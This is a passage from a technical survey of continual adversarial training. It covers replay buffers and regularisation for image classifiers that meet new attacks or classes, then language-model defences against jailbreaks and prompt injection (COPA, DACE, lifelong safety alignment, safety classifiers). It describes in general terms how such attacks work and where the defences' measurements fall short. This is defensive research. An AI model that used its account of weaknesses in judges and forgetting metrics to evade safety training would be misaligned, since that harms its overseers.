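Dai and colleagues take a different approach that needs neither old attacks nor a copy of the old model. They try to make the network's outputs less sensitive to attacks, and justify this with a theorem about logits, the class scores that a network computes just before turning them into probabilities. Write z(x) for the logits on picture x, and L₁ and L₂ for the model's average losses under two attacks, with L₁ the larger. With probability at least 1−ρ,

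$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;M_1\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\|z(x')-z(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\|z(x')-z(x_i)\|_2\Big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

- C₁(x) and C₂(x) are the sets of pictures that each attack may make from x. Each maximum is therefore the furthest that an attack can move the logits.
- M₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the logits move. For cross-entropy it is √2.
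- M₂ is the largest possible loss.
- The square root allows for having only n sample pictures. With M₂ = 1, ρ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, this last term is about 0.014.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If neither attack can move the logits far from their values on the clean image, the logits under the two attacks must be close to each other, so their losses must be similar. A corollary gives the same bound on the gap between the clean loss and the loss under the worse of the two attacks.

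The theorem limits the gap between two losses, not the losses themselves, so even a useless network that gives the same output for every image has a gap of zero. The theorem also compares two attacks on a single model, whereas measuring forgetting means comparing the model's performance under the same attack before and after an update. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended the theory to different models.

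Training against one attack does not necessarily reduce the other attack's term either. Suppose the first attack can move the logits by 1 on average and the second by 6. Halving the first distance alone lowers the total only from 7 to 6.5. Whether the second distance also falls depends on how the attacks are related, and experiments show that the benefit can go in only one direction. On CIFAR-10, making a network less sensitive to ℓ2 attacks raised its accuracy under StAdv, which shifts parts of the image, from 0.79% to 17.44%. Making another network less sensitive to StAdv left its ℓ2 accuracy at about 5%.

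### The penalty with and without replay

The penalty itself, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, is the part of the bound that belongs to the attack in use:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\|z(x')-z(x_i)\|_2$$

Here m is the number of training images, C is the set of images the current attack may produce, and λ is usually 0.5. To save time, the program approximates the maximum with a single gradient step. The ℓ2 distance is between logits, so the penalty works with any attack that has a usable gradient.

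Dai and colleagues tested the penalty with and without regenerated replay. The table shows the final union accuracy (%) over four attacks after ten epochs of training on each update. "Replay" means choosing among all known attacks according to the model's error. The penalised networks had the penalty from the start of initial training.

| Dataset and first attack | Newest attack only | Penalty alone | Replay alone | Replay and penalty |
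|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.49 | 19.20 | 29.44 | 34.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 15.78 | 24.19 | 37.23 | 38.24 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 22.55 | 35.62 | 36.31 | 42.62 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.29 | 42.96 | 50.55 | 51.95 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 1.42 | 3.83 | 10.57 | 8.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 9.92 | 7.99 | 15.83 | 15.96 |

Replay alone beat the penalty alone in all six cases, though narrowly in one. Adding the penalty to replay gained 5.48 points on the first CIFAR-10 sequence but only 1.01 on the second.

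On ImageNette, the gains were much smaller than on CIFAR-10 after each of the first two updates but slightly larger by the end, at 6.31 and 1.40 points, although Dai and colleagues describe them as generally much smaller. On CIFAR-100, the penalty made no real difference in one sequence and led to a 2.46-point drop in the other. Dai and colleagues think resisting several attacks at once is too hard on that dataset, where even clean accuracy is only 60–70%.

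The penalty's effect is clearer in the first CIFAR-10 sequence. After ℓ2 and then StAdv, the network trained only on the newest attack had lost 24 points of ℓ2 accuracy, while the network trained with the penalty had lost 8. After a third attack, ℓ∞, the penalty alone had a union accuracy of 36.66%, well above the 28.96% of replay alone.

The fourth attack, ReColor, reversed that result. During this update, the accuracy of the network with the penalty alone fell from 47.33% to 25.77% under StAdv. Its backward transfer over the whole sequence was about −20 points, hardly better than the −22 without any protection. With replay it was about −3, with or without the penalty. So replay was the main reason the network kept its earlier defences. The penalty helped mainly by increasing the network's initial robustness to each attack. Just after the StAdv update, for instance, accuracy under StAdv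 was 65.14% with replay and the penalty, compared with 54.27% with replay alone.

A larger experiment on ImageNette supports this reading. Dai and colleagues took networks trained without the penalty and fine-tuned them with replay on 144 pairs of old and new attacks. Adding the penalty during fine-tuning usually raised union accuracy and accuracy under the new attack, with some loss of accuracy on clean images. But accuracy under the old attack rose for some pairs and fell for others, and it generally fell when the new attack was ℓ∞. Penalising sensitivity to random noise instead, which takes less computation, lowered union accuracy for many pairs.

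The ReColor update was also largely unnecessary. The network with the penalty alone already scored 68.62% under ReColor. Training on ReColor raised this to only 69.26% and reduced union accuracy over all four attacks from 36.62% to 19.20%. Skipping the update would have kept union accuracy slightly above the 36.02% that replay reached on this sequence by training on the worst known attack for each picture. Because an update that gains little can still weaken earlier defences, a defender without old attacks should test the current model against a new attack before training on it.

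## Replay when new classes arrive during adversarial training

A classifier has to be trained on a new class to recognise it, whereas a developer can sometimes skip training on a new attack. Suppose a network resists PGD on pictures of cats and trucks, and the developer wants to add dogs. Although the attack stays the same, training on dogs may leave the network unable to classify attacked pictures of cats, either because it has lost its resistance to PGD or because it no longer recognises cats. A replay buffer therefore has to preserve both recognition and robustness.

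### What the defender still has

When new classes arrive, the defender still has the attack but may have deleted most of the old images. With new attacks, a defender who keeps the training images can usually rerun an old attack, because the list of known attacks only grows in Dai and colleagues' framing of the problem. For new classes, the buffer holds a small sample of the old images, unaltered and labeled, and the training program attacks them afresh at each replay. The resulting adversarial examples can't weaken as stored ones do, but there may be too few of them.

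Mi, Tang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023, published at ICCV 2025), trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, with PGD at 8/255 in all five stages. They then gave the final network a class-incremental test, in which it chose among all ten classes, and a task-incremental test, in which it was told which pair of classes an image came from and chose between those two. The table shows accuracy (%) with plain replay, which saves a random sample of old images.

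| Training | Ten classes, clean | Ten classes, PGD(20) | Known pair, clean | Known pair, PGD(20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 19.34 | 15.65 | 65.33 | 27.71 |
| 200 saved pictures | 28.18 | 17.86 | 84.49 | 44.30 |
| 5,120 saved pictures | 61.88 | 27.28 | 91.24 | 56.59 |
| Joint training | 79.33 | 50.93 | 94.80 | 74.63 |

Without a buffer, the network scored just under 20% on clean images, about what it would score if it recognised only the last two classes. Its PGD accuracy on ten classes is therefore a poor measure of its robustness, because it misclassified the older classes even without an attack.

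The known-pair test better separates the loss of clean accuracy from the loss of robustness. With 200 saved pictures, the network was 10 points behind joint training on clean pictures but 30 points behind under PGD. It could still tell the older classes apart, but it had lost most of its defence. Its 44.30% accuracy under PGD was below the 50% that a network would score by giving the same answer to every picture in a pair.

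### Why attacked pictures of new classes speed up forgetting

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even in joint training, where it took Mi and colleagues' network from 91.81% to 79.33%. With 200 saved pictures it did more damage, lowering clean accuracy from 48.80% to 28.18%. Their explanation starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, the class scores z:

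$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i\;\;(i\neq y),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1$$

Here pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i, and y is the true class. Each training step lowers the score of every wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose the network gives a clean picture of a dog a 5% probability of being a cat, and PGD raises this to 60%. Training on the attacked picture then lowers the cat score twelve times as strongly as training on the clean one would. Training on attacked cat pictures from the buffer raises the score again, but there are only 200 saved pictures and 10,000 new ones.

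As evidence, Mi and colleagues show that attacked pictures produce larger gradients than clean ones, especially early in training. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because they measure the total size of the gradient rather than the part that lowers old classes. *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) describes the same mechanism.

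### Calibrating the scores

The remedy of Mi and colleagues subtracts a correction from each class score before computing the training loss:

$$z_i^{\text{cal}}=z_i-v_i,\qquad v_i=-\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}-\alpha_i$$

The number of training pictures in class i is nᵢ, so a class with few pictures gets a large correction. In the last CIFAR-10 stage, an evenly divided buffer of 200 pictures holds 25 from each old class, while each new class has 5,000 training pictures. Even without α, an old class's correction exceeds a new class's by log 200, or about 5.3, which divides the odds of "cat" against "dog" by 200.

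If cat and dog were the only classes, calibration would reduce the attacked dog's probability of being a cat from 60% to below 1%, so training would barely lower the cat score. For a saved cat, calibration would raise a 10% probability of being a dog to about 96%, so training would lower the dog score much more.

The constant α strengthens the effect. It must be larger for new classes than for old ones, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Mi and colleagues set it to 3.5. The network has outputs for all ten classes from the start. For classes that have not arrived, the program uses the average correction of the classes seen so far.

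### Choosing which pictures to save

The second part of the method selects images for the buffer. While PGD(10) attacks an image, the program counts the steps at which the network misclassifies the image. It then fills the buffer at random from images with a count below five. Counting requires no extra forward or backward passes, since adversarial training already runs the attack.

Mi and colleagues want to keep pictures close to a class boundary out of the buffer because they think a small buffer causes gradient obfuscation. Uninformative gradients usually make a defence look stronger than it is, as with the quantizer of Cai and colleagues, but Mi and colleagues are concerned about how they affect training. In their account, the network overfits to the few saved pictures, its gradients become biased, and it learns less from the attacks used in training. The final network would then actually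 be less robust.

Gradient obfuscation is inferred from how closely the gradients of a continually trained network align with those of a jointly trained one. These gradients align better with 5,120 saved images than with 200. But networks with different weights can have different gradients that are equally useful to an attacker, so poor alignment does not establish obfuscation.

The paper's *Supplementary Materials* allow a more direct comparison with RayS, an attack that needs no gradients and uses only the network's predicted labels. With 200 saved CIFAR-10 images, a network trained with replay and TRADES scored 15.53% under AutoAttack but 7.55% under RayS, so AutoAttack may have made it look about twice as robust as it was. With 5,120 images, the scores were 16.18% and 17.90%, respectively. This is what we would expect if a small buffer caused obfuscation in the usual sense. It is only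 a hint, though, because the gaps on CIFAR-100 were under 1.5 points and the small-buffer CIFAR-10 results varied a lot between runs.

### How much the method helped

The table gives accuracy (%) in the class-incremental test, on clean pictures and then under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 arrived in ten stages of ten classes.

| Dataset and buffer | Replay, PGD training | With the method | Replay, TRADES | With the method |
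|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 28.18 / 16.94 | 35.68 / 18.16 | 22.42 / 15.53 | 43.34 / 18.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | 61.88 / 26.69 | 64.34 / 30.49 | 20.36 / 16.18 | 39.80 / 21.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 11.94 / 5.54 | 24.14 / 6.68 | 7.59 / 5.11 | 23.24 / 7.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 18.77 / 7.01 | 31.93 / 9.16 | 9.50 / 5.01 | 28.73 / 11.02 |

Clean accuracy often rose by more than 10 points, while robust accuracy rose by 1 to 6. Storing more images in the buffer improved robustness more. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the larger buffer alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack by nearly 10 points.

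Results elsewhere were uneven. On Split-Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed below 3% with or without the method. A vision transformer on CIFAR-10 gained far more than the ResNet, rising from 17.71% to 30.24% with 200 saved pictures. The size of one clean accuracy gain is uncertain. For PGD training with the method and 200 pictures, the paper gives 35.68%, but the *Supplementary Materials* give 47.70% for what appears to be the same setting, although the robust accuracies in the two tables agree closely.

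The ablation used TRADES and 200 saved CIFAR-10 images. Forgetting is the average drop, in points, from the best accuracy on each earlier pair of classes to the final accuracy on that pair.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD(20) accuracy | Forgetting under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 22.42 | 15.72 | 64.95 |
| With calibration | 37.88 | 18.58 | 21.77 |
| With calibration and selection | 37.45 | 19.81 | 9.61 |
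| With the correction for future classes too | 43.34 | 19.85 | 30.78 |

Most of the improvement came from calibration. Selection added 1.23 points of robust accuracy, less than the variation between runs. Used alone, selection slightly reduced class-incremental robustness, to 15.50%.

Final accuracy is a better guide here than forgetting. Robust accuracy rose by only 4 points, while forgetting fell much further, in part because the protected networks had less to forget. Adding forgetting back to the final scores gives the average of the best PGD accuracies on the five pairs, which was about 68% with replay only, 36% with calibration, and 27% with both calibration and selection. The replay-only average is higher partly because a network that no longer predicts its old classes only has to distinguish between two new ones, which inflates its early scores.

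Mi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that applied the same calibration while searching for adversarial examples, but it was weaker than the standard attack. The full method with 200 pictures scored 41.76% under the adapted AutoAttack, almost as high as on clean pictures, and 18.35% under the standard version. The lower figure is the better estimate of robustness, and a better-designed adaptive attack might reduce it further.

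### Recognition without robustness

Cho and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST ran a broader comparison, first posted in 2023 and published in 2025. They tested three forms of adversarial training, three forms of adversarial distillation and ten continual-learning methods adapted to train on attacked images. They also tested an earlier defence designed for new classes and their own method, FLAIR. Here are some of their results for CIFAR-10 in five stages, given as accuracy (%) on clean images and under AutoAttack.

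| Method | No buffer | 500 pictures | 2,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 18.98 / 16.27 | 34.71 / 19.30 | 52.73 / 23.86 |
| ER-ACE | not applicable | 52.42 / 13.12 | 62.93 / 19.57 |
| iCaRL | 40.24 / 14.77 | 52.53 / 23.26 | 57.78 / 25.87 |
| FLAIR | 43.64 / 17.02 | 52.33 / 24.11 | 63.81 / 27.65 |
| FLAIR+ | 44.22 / 20.46 | 50.80 / 24.74 | 61.29 / 30.06 |

ER-ACE restricts the loss on new pictures to the classes in the current batch, so training on attacked dogs no longer lowers the cat score. With 2,000 saved pictures, its clean accuracy was 10 points higher than that of PGD training with the same buffer, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 4 points lower. Lowering the cat score on attacked dogs makes a network forget cats, but it probably also teaches the network that an attacked dog is not a cat. Removing this effect preserves recognition but makes it easier for an attacker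 to get a dog classified as a cat. This may also be why Mi and colleagues' calibration improved clean accuracy much more than robustness.

iCaRL trains the new network to match the old one's outputs on clean pictures. With no buffer, it recognised twice as many pictures as PGD training but resisted the attack on slightly fewer. Matching clean outputs evidently does not preserve a defence.

### The loss of flatness and the KAIST remedy

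Robust networks usually have a flat loss around each image, meaning that small changes to the image barely change the loss. Cho and colleagues argue that this flatness disappears for old classes as new ones arrive. They measured how much the network's input gradients on an earlier task had changed by the end of training. On CIFAR-10 without a buffer, the average change was 1.641 with PGD training and 0.582 with FLAIR. This measure would also increase if the loss became flatter, so it doesn't show on its own that flatness was lost, but their plots of the loss surface support the claim.

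FLAIR's loss for an attacked picture x′ has three parts:

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}_{\text{new}}\big(f_t(x'),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{BCE}_{\text{old}}\big(f_t(x'),f_{t-1}(x')\big)+\beta\,D\big(\Delta f_t,\Delta f_{t-1}\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The first term trains only the outputs for new classes. The α term holds the old outputs close to those of the previous network on the same attacked picture, which should limit the weakness seen in ER-ACE. In the last term, Δf = f(x′) − f(x) is the change in output that the attack causes. For a small change δ to the picture,

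$$\Delta f\approx\nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(x)\,\delta$$

where H contains the second derivatives. Matching Δf between the two networks therefore preserves some of the slope and curvature without computing H, though only along the direction of the attack. FLAIR+ adds stronger image augmentation, such as random changes of colour and shape.

In the ablation without a buffer, separated outputs and distillation reached 15.84% under AutoAttack. Matching Δf raised this to 17.02%, and augmentation raised it to 20.46%. Augmentation helps other methods too. With 2,000 saved images, an augmented version of LUCIR, another replay method, scored 29.81%, almost the same as FLAIR+ at 30.06%. FLAIR+ had a clearer lead on SVHN, scoring 40.10% compared with 33.16% for the best augmented competing method.

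LUCIR's results also show that backward transfer can be misleading when new classes arrive. FLAIR+ and the augmented version of LUCIR finished a quarter of a point apart under AutoAttack, but backward transfer was −12.49 points for FLAIR+ and −56.48 for LUCIR. LUCIR's figure was lower because it had scored much higher on each new pair of classes just after learning it.

### An early defence that used boundary pictures

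*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Task-Aware Boundary Augmentation, the earlier defence in the KAIST comparison. This method selects the easily attacked pictures that Mi and colleagues exclude. It takes an old picture and a new one that the network got wrong under attack, blends them in nearly equal parts, and blends their labels in the same proportions. This is meant to maintain the boundary between old and new classes.

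Bai and colleagues reported that replay with blends and 2,000 saved CIFAR-10 images reached 38.41% accuracy under PGD(7) and 19.74% under AutoAttack, compared with 36.83% and 16.71% for replay without the blends. When they saved boundary images instead of blending them, accuracy was 36.91% under PGD but fell to 10.88% under AutoAttack, a drop that the PGD test alone would have missed.

Cho and colleagues had no public code and could not reproduce the benefit of blending. In their reimplementation, equal blending scored 18.45% under AutoAttack, while giving the old image no weight scored 24.18%. Differences in training may explain some of this result, but the benefit of blending remains unconfirmed.

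### Adversarial changes that protect recognition only

A method with a similar name has a different purpose. Kumari, Wang and colleagues, in *Retrospective Adversarial Replay for Continual Learning*, a 2022 paper, use adversarial changes to help a network remember old classes, with no attacker in mind. Their program works as follows:

1. Make a trial update on the new pictures alone.
2. Pair each replayed picture with the new picture whose features are most similar under the trial weights.
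3. Alter the old picture slightly so that its features move closer to those of its partner.
4. Undo the trial update, and train on the altered picture with its original label.

With 200 saved CIFAR-10 images, Kumari and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 25.7% to 33.2% by changing the images in a chosen direction. Random changes of the same size reached only 28.5%, so the direction mattered. They measured accuracy and forgetting only on clean images, so they did not test whether a defence against adversarial attacks survived.

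Their result fits the gradient argument of Mi and colleagues. Training on a cat image altered to resemble a dog raises the cat score, while training on a dog image altered to resemble a cat lowers it. Adversarial changes can therefore slow forgetting or speed it up, depending on which classes' images are altered. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2026) replaces saved images with new ones altered to resemble old classes, again to preserve recognition of those classes.

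### What carries over to new attacks

Logit calibration has no effect when only the attack changes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class, so each class would get the same correction and the probabilities would not change. Selecting images by difficulty could still be used, but an image that resists PGD may be easy to fool by shifting its parts, and the measured benefit was small even with a single attack.

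The clearest practical lesson is to save unaltered images, because a defender can later run any known attack on them, including one discovered after the buffer was filled. A buffer of attacked images mainly preserves the old attack. Storing more images also helped in nearly every comparison, so a defender who is allowed to keep the whole training set has little reason to use a small buffer.

*Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025) provides some evidence on how quickly stored attacks go out of date. Kim and Lee trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten stages without adversarial training. They counted an attack as successful only if the final network classified the clean picture correctly, so that errors from forgetting were not mistaken for lost robustness. For iCaRL, PGD pictures made against the first-stage network succeeded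 70.2% of the time, compared with 89.1% for pictures made against the final one. Stored attacks may therefore keep much of their strength as a network changes, although undefended networks are easy to fool and the two figures cover different sets of classes. The boundary method, FLAIR and FLAIR+ all lowered these success rates, but FGSM pictures made one stage earlier still succeeded nearly half the time in some tests, which an attacker with an old copy of the model could exploit.

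None of these experiments can show whether a defence against PGD survives training on a different attack. The network trains against PGD at every stage, if only on new classes, which reinforces whatever it has learned about PGD in general. To test the effect of adding a new class and a new attack together, a developer could add dogs under StAdv while replaying cats under PGD, then test both classes under both attacks. If the network misclassified attacked cats only under StAdv, it would have kept its old defence without extending the new one to cats. If it also misclassified them under PGD but still recognised clean cats, it would have forgotten the old defence.

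## Replay and attack ordering in language-model defences

Language models can also forget a defence against one kind of malicious prompt when developers later train them against another. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in a web page, email or other input so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. New kinds of both keep appearing after deployment.

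### What changes when the attack is a prompt

An attack on an image has a perturbation budget, ε, which researchers can raise to check that accuracy falls. Prompt attacks have no comparable budget, because an attacker may rewrite the whole text. Ranking them by difficulty is therefore largely a matter of judgement, unless researchers measure how often each attack succeeds against a particular model.

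Language models are also harder to score than image classifiers, because they write free text instead of choosing a label. Another model (the judge) usually classifies that text as safe or unsafe. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of malicious prompts that get an unsafe response. Most models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that fails once can work the next time. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers must also test it on harmless requests.

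Some developers leave the answering model unchanged and add a guardrail, a separate classifier that labels each prompt safe or unsafe. All the earlier points about accuracy and forgetting apply to guardrails with little change.

Stored prompts may also stay effective longer than stored images, because PGD fits its perturbations to one set of weights, whereas a human-written trick often works on many models. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence usually succeed more often than standard tests suggest, so the attack success rates below are probably too low.

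### Replaying the attacks that a model handles worst

*COPA* (Sood, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) is the closest counterpart to an image replay buffer combined with a curriculum. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, against nine kinds of prompt injection in order of increasing complexity. The trained model writes the answers itself, so it is not a classifier.

Their buffer holds 60 pairs. Each pair consists of a malicious prompt x, a safe response y_s and an unsafe response y_u. If 60 is the total, each of the eight earlier variants has only seven or eight pairs by the last stage. For each new variant, the training program does the following:

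1. Recompute the margin of every stored pair, which measures how strongly the current model prefers the safe response.
2. Mix prompts from the new variant with stored prompts, favouring those with low margins.
3. Have the model write several new answers to each prompt, and have a judge score each one 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe).
4. Make answers that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely.
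5. After 30 updates, add the new variant's pairs to the buffer.

Steps 3 and 4 are a standard method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The margin and the chance of choosing a stored pair b are

$$m=\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x),\qquad p(b)=\frac{e^{-m_b/\eta}}{\sum_{b'}e^{-m_{b'}/\eta}}$$

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y in reply to x. The temperature η controls how strongly the program favours low margins. With η = 1 and three stored pairs, the chances might be:

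| Margin | e^(−margin) | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 26% |
| −1 | 2.718 | 70.5% |

Real margins can differ far more than this, because the logarithms add up over every word of a response. At the same temperature, a pair with a margin of 10 would be about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with a margin of 20. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, so a pair with a long safe response and a short unsafe one may get a low margin even if the model handles the attack well. Sood and colleagues also balance replay across variants, which should stop a few pairs from crowding out every other kind of attack.

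### What the COPA ablation supports

Sood and colleagues changed the replay rule and the optimiser separately. Average performance in the table is the share of attacks resisted, averaged over the variants seen so far and then over all nine stages.

| Version | Attack success | Backward transfer | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 0.035 | +0.028 | 0.850 |
| Uniform replay | 0.163 | +0.003 | 0.600 |
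| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.335 | −0.231 | 0.626 |

Margin weighting cut attack success by more than three quarters, but probably not by preventing forgetting. Backward transfer was already slightly positive with uniform replay, so on average the model ended up no worse against earlier variants than when it first learned them. COPA's backward transfer was only 0.025 higher. When Sood and colleagues ran COPA on two other small models, backward transfer fell as low as −0.052, so it varied more between models than between the two replay rules.

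They attribute the low average performance of uniform replay to defences that weakened partway through the sequence. That is possible if the defences later recovered, since backward transfer ignores the stages in between. Alternatively, the model might have learned each defence less well to begin with. Its success rates after each stage would distinguish the two explanations.

Weighting might help because GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its prompt, so a prompt whose answers all get the same score teaches the model almost nothing. With four answers per prompt, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time produces a mixture of safe and unsafe answers in only about 4% of groups, while one that succeeds half the time does so in 87.5%. Uniform replay may therefore spend much of its time on attacks that the model already resists. Very sharp weighting could also fail, by choosing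 prompts that always get an unsafe answer.

The optimiser had a much larger effect on retention. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the stored safe and unsafe responses, whereas GRPO trains on new ones that the current model generates. Comparing them is therefore somewhat like comparing stored with regenerated replay, except that the malicious prompts stay the same. The two optimisers also differ in other ways, so fresh responses may not fully explain the gap in retention.

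Sood and colleagues did not run COPA without replay, so it is unknown how much forgetting replay prevented. Three existing defences did worse than COPA in the same sequence, with attack success rates from 0.104 to 0.221 and negative backward transfer. Although the paper calls these defences static, they must have been learning and forgetting during the sequence, because a model that never changed would have a backward transfer of exactly zero.

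### An order that nobody varied

In COPA, Sood and colleagues ordered attacks only from simple to complex, so their results do not show whether that order helped. Order mattered in Zhou and Hua's image experiments, probably because a large perturbation budget includes every smaller one. A complex prompt injection need not include the simpler ones, so their result may not apply to prompt injection.

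*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a better design for testing the effect of order. It tests whether replay keeps a language model safe while the model learns three ordinary tasks, in all six possible orders. The paper also cites an earlier two-task experiment in which safety declined more when ordinary training came after safety training than when it came before. These tasks are not attacks, so the results can't show whether attack order matters for COPA.

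Nine variants have 362,880 possible orders, but testing just the reverse order and a few random ones, each with and without replay, would be informative. The unfavourable orders matter most because, after deployment, attackers choose which attack comes next.

### DACE and its definition of forgetting

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models against each other. An attacker rewrites harmful requests, and a defender tries to answer them safely. The attacker earns a reward for variety across 120 combinations of topic and style, and the defender trains on a mixture of new and replayed attacks. The defender generates text, so it is not a classifier.

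Yu and colleagues define adversarial forgetting between training steps t₀ and t as a rise in

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb E_{x\in H_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

above a set tolerance. H_{t₀} contains the attacks that got an unsafe response at step t₀, and ASR_t(x) is the chance that attack x works on the defender at step t.

This definition can miss forgetting because it starts from attacks the defender had not yet learned to resist. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time at step 100, training lowers this to 5%, and it climbs back to 40% by the end. The success rate has risen 35 points from its low, but F is −50 points, which counts as an improvement. Wang and Ding's test had the opposite bias because it started only from images the model had classified correctly. A fairer test would compare the final success rate with the rate just after the defender trained on the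 attack.

### How the DACE replay pool works

For each attack in the pool, the program keeps two counts, s for replays in which the attack worked and f for replays in which it failed. Its threat estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack enters the pool only after it has worked once, so it starts with s = 1, f = 0 and an estimate of 2/3. The program then updates the pool as follows:

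1. At the start of each round, multiply both counts by 0.9, so that old evidence counts for less.
2. At each training step, draw a random number for every attack from a Beta(1+s, 1+f) distribution, whose mean is the threat estimate.
3. Replay the 32 attacks with the highest numbers, together with 64 new ones.
4. Have the defender write four answers to each. If any answer to a replayed attack is unsafe, add 1 to that attack's s; otherwise add 1 to its f.
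5. Remove a replayed attack if its estimate is below 0.45 and s + f is above 2.

The random draw in step 2, known as Thompson sampling, gives little-tested attacks a chance of being tested again. An attack with one success and one failure has the same estimate, 0.5, as an attack with five of each. But the standard deviation of the draws is 0.22 for the first attack and 0.14 for the second, so the first is more likely to get a very high number and another test.

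Step 4 makes the estimate cautious, because an attack that works 10% of the time will produce at least one unsafe answer out of four about 34% of the time, and the program then records a success. Step 5 is less cautious, because two failures can be enough to remove a new attack (s = 1 and f = 2 give an estimate of 0.4). If the defender later loses its resistance to that attack, the program will not detect this unless the attacker finds the attack again. COPA avoids this problem by rechecking every stored pair at each new stage, which is practical with 60 pairs but would take longer with DACE's limit of 4,000.

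The ten-round experiment is also a weak test of the decay in step 1, because evidence counted in the first round keeps about 35% of its original weight even after ten multiplications.

### Evidence that the pool preserved earlier defences

Yu and colleagues saved 4,000 attacks from around each of three training steps and later ran them against the final defender. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

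| Training | Attacks from step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the replay pool | 24.5 | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| Full DACE | 7.3 | 7.8 | 8.1 |

Without the pool, the oldest attacks worked best, as expected if the defender was gradually forgetting. With the pool, an attack's age made almost no difference. These results are stronger evidence of forgetting than Wang and Ding's on CIFAR-10, which showed hardly any trend with attack age.

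The comparison is limited because each version ran once and faced its own attacker, so the two rows use different prompts. The full system had also trained repeatedly on some of the saved prompts and may have learned to recognise them. In another test, which addresses this second problem, Yu and colleagues had earlier versions of the attacker write new prompts for later versions of the defender, and no more than 1.88% succeeded. They didn't report the same test without the pool, which would have shown how much of this resistance came from replay.

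Replay alone did little for overall robustness. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against MAGIC, an earlier method that also trains an attacker and a defender together. Adding only the replay pool lowered this to 17.8%, a difference not much larger than the variation between MAGIC runs. Attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against the full system, and removing its pool raised that to 16.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that replay is worthwhile only when the pool covers a wide range of attacks.

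These percentages come from the judge that also supplied the defender's training reward. When Yu and colleagues rescored the main models with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time against DACE and 26.2% against MAGIC, so DACE's lead almost disappeared. With a third judge, the rates were 25.7% for DACE and 46.7% for MAGIC. They did not rescore the versions with parts removed, so the effect of the pool under an independent judge is unknown.

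### Going back to the first model

A developer can avoid overwriting earlier defences by starting each update from the original model instead of the previous version. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) kept the original defender and every successful attack. At each update, they trained the original again on all of these attacks, along with ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. This is close to joint training, except that it starts from a model that already resists many attacks. The defender is another system that writes answers rather than classifying inputs.

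They ran two updates. Before the first, an attacker model that had trained against the defender succeeded on 73% of harmful goals, and the update lowered this to 4%. Further training of the attacker raised it to 9%, and the second update lowered it to 7%. Success on six known attacks averaged 12.5% at the start and zero after the second update. (The paper gives the starting average as 15.0%, apparently because it divides the total by five.)

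The second update caused no visible forgetting, but the test could hardly have detected any. Five of the six known attacks each succeeded at most 4% of the time before training, so nearly all the improvement came from the sixth. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with continuing from the latest defender, and they did not run the first round's attacker against the final model. They warn that forgetting may appear over more rounds.

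*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes the same approach in a commercial safety classifier. Whenever a new threat appears, the developers retrain the classifier from its base model on all retained data, including earlier attacks. They deploy an update only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat. On one category of political misinformation, the score rose from 21.56 in the first version to 98.98 two versions later. Scores on the early threats stayed high through the last of six updates. The report does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier attacks, because it does not include a version trained only on new data.

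Its comparison with AdaptiveGuard, another classifier, is less informative about forgetting. AdaptiveGuard performed almost as well on jailbreaks but scored only 18.80 on misinformation. This low score looks more like a failure to learn to detect a new kind of harm than the loss of an old defence.

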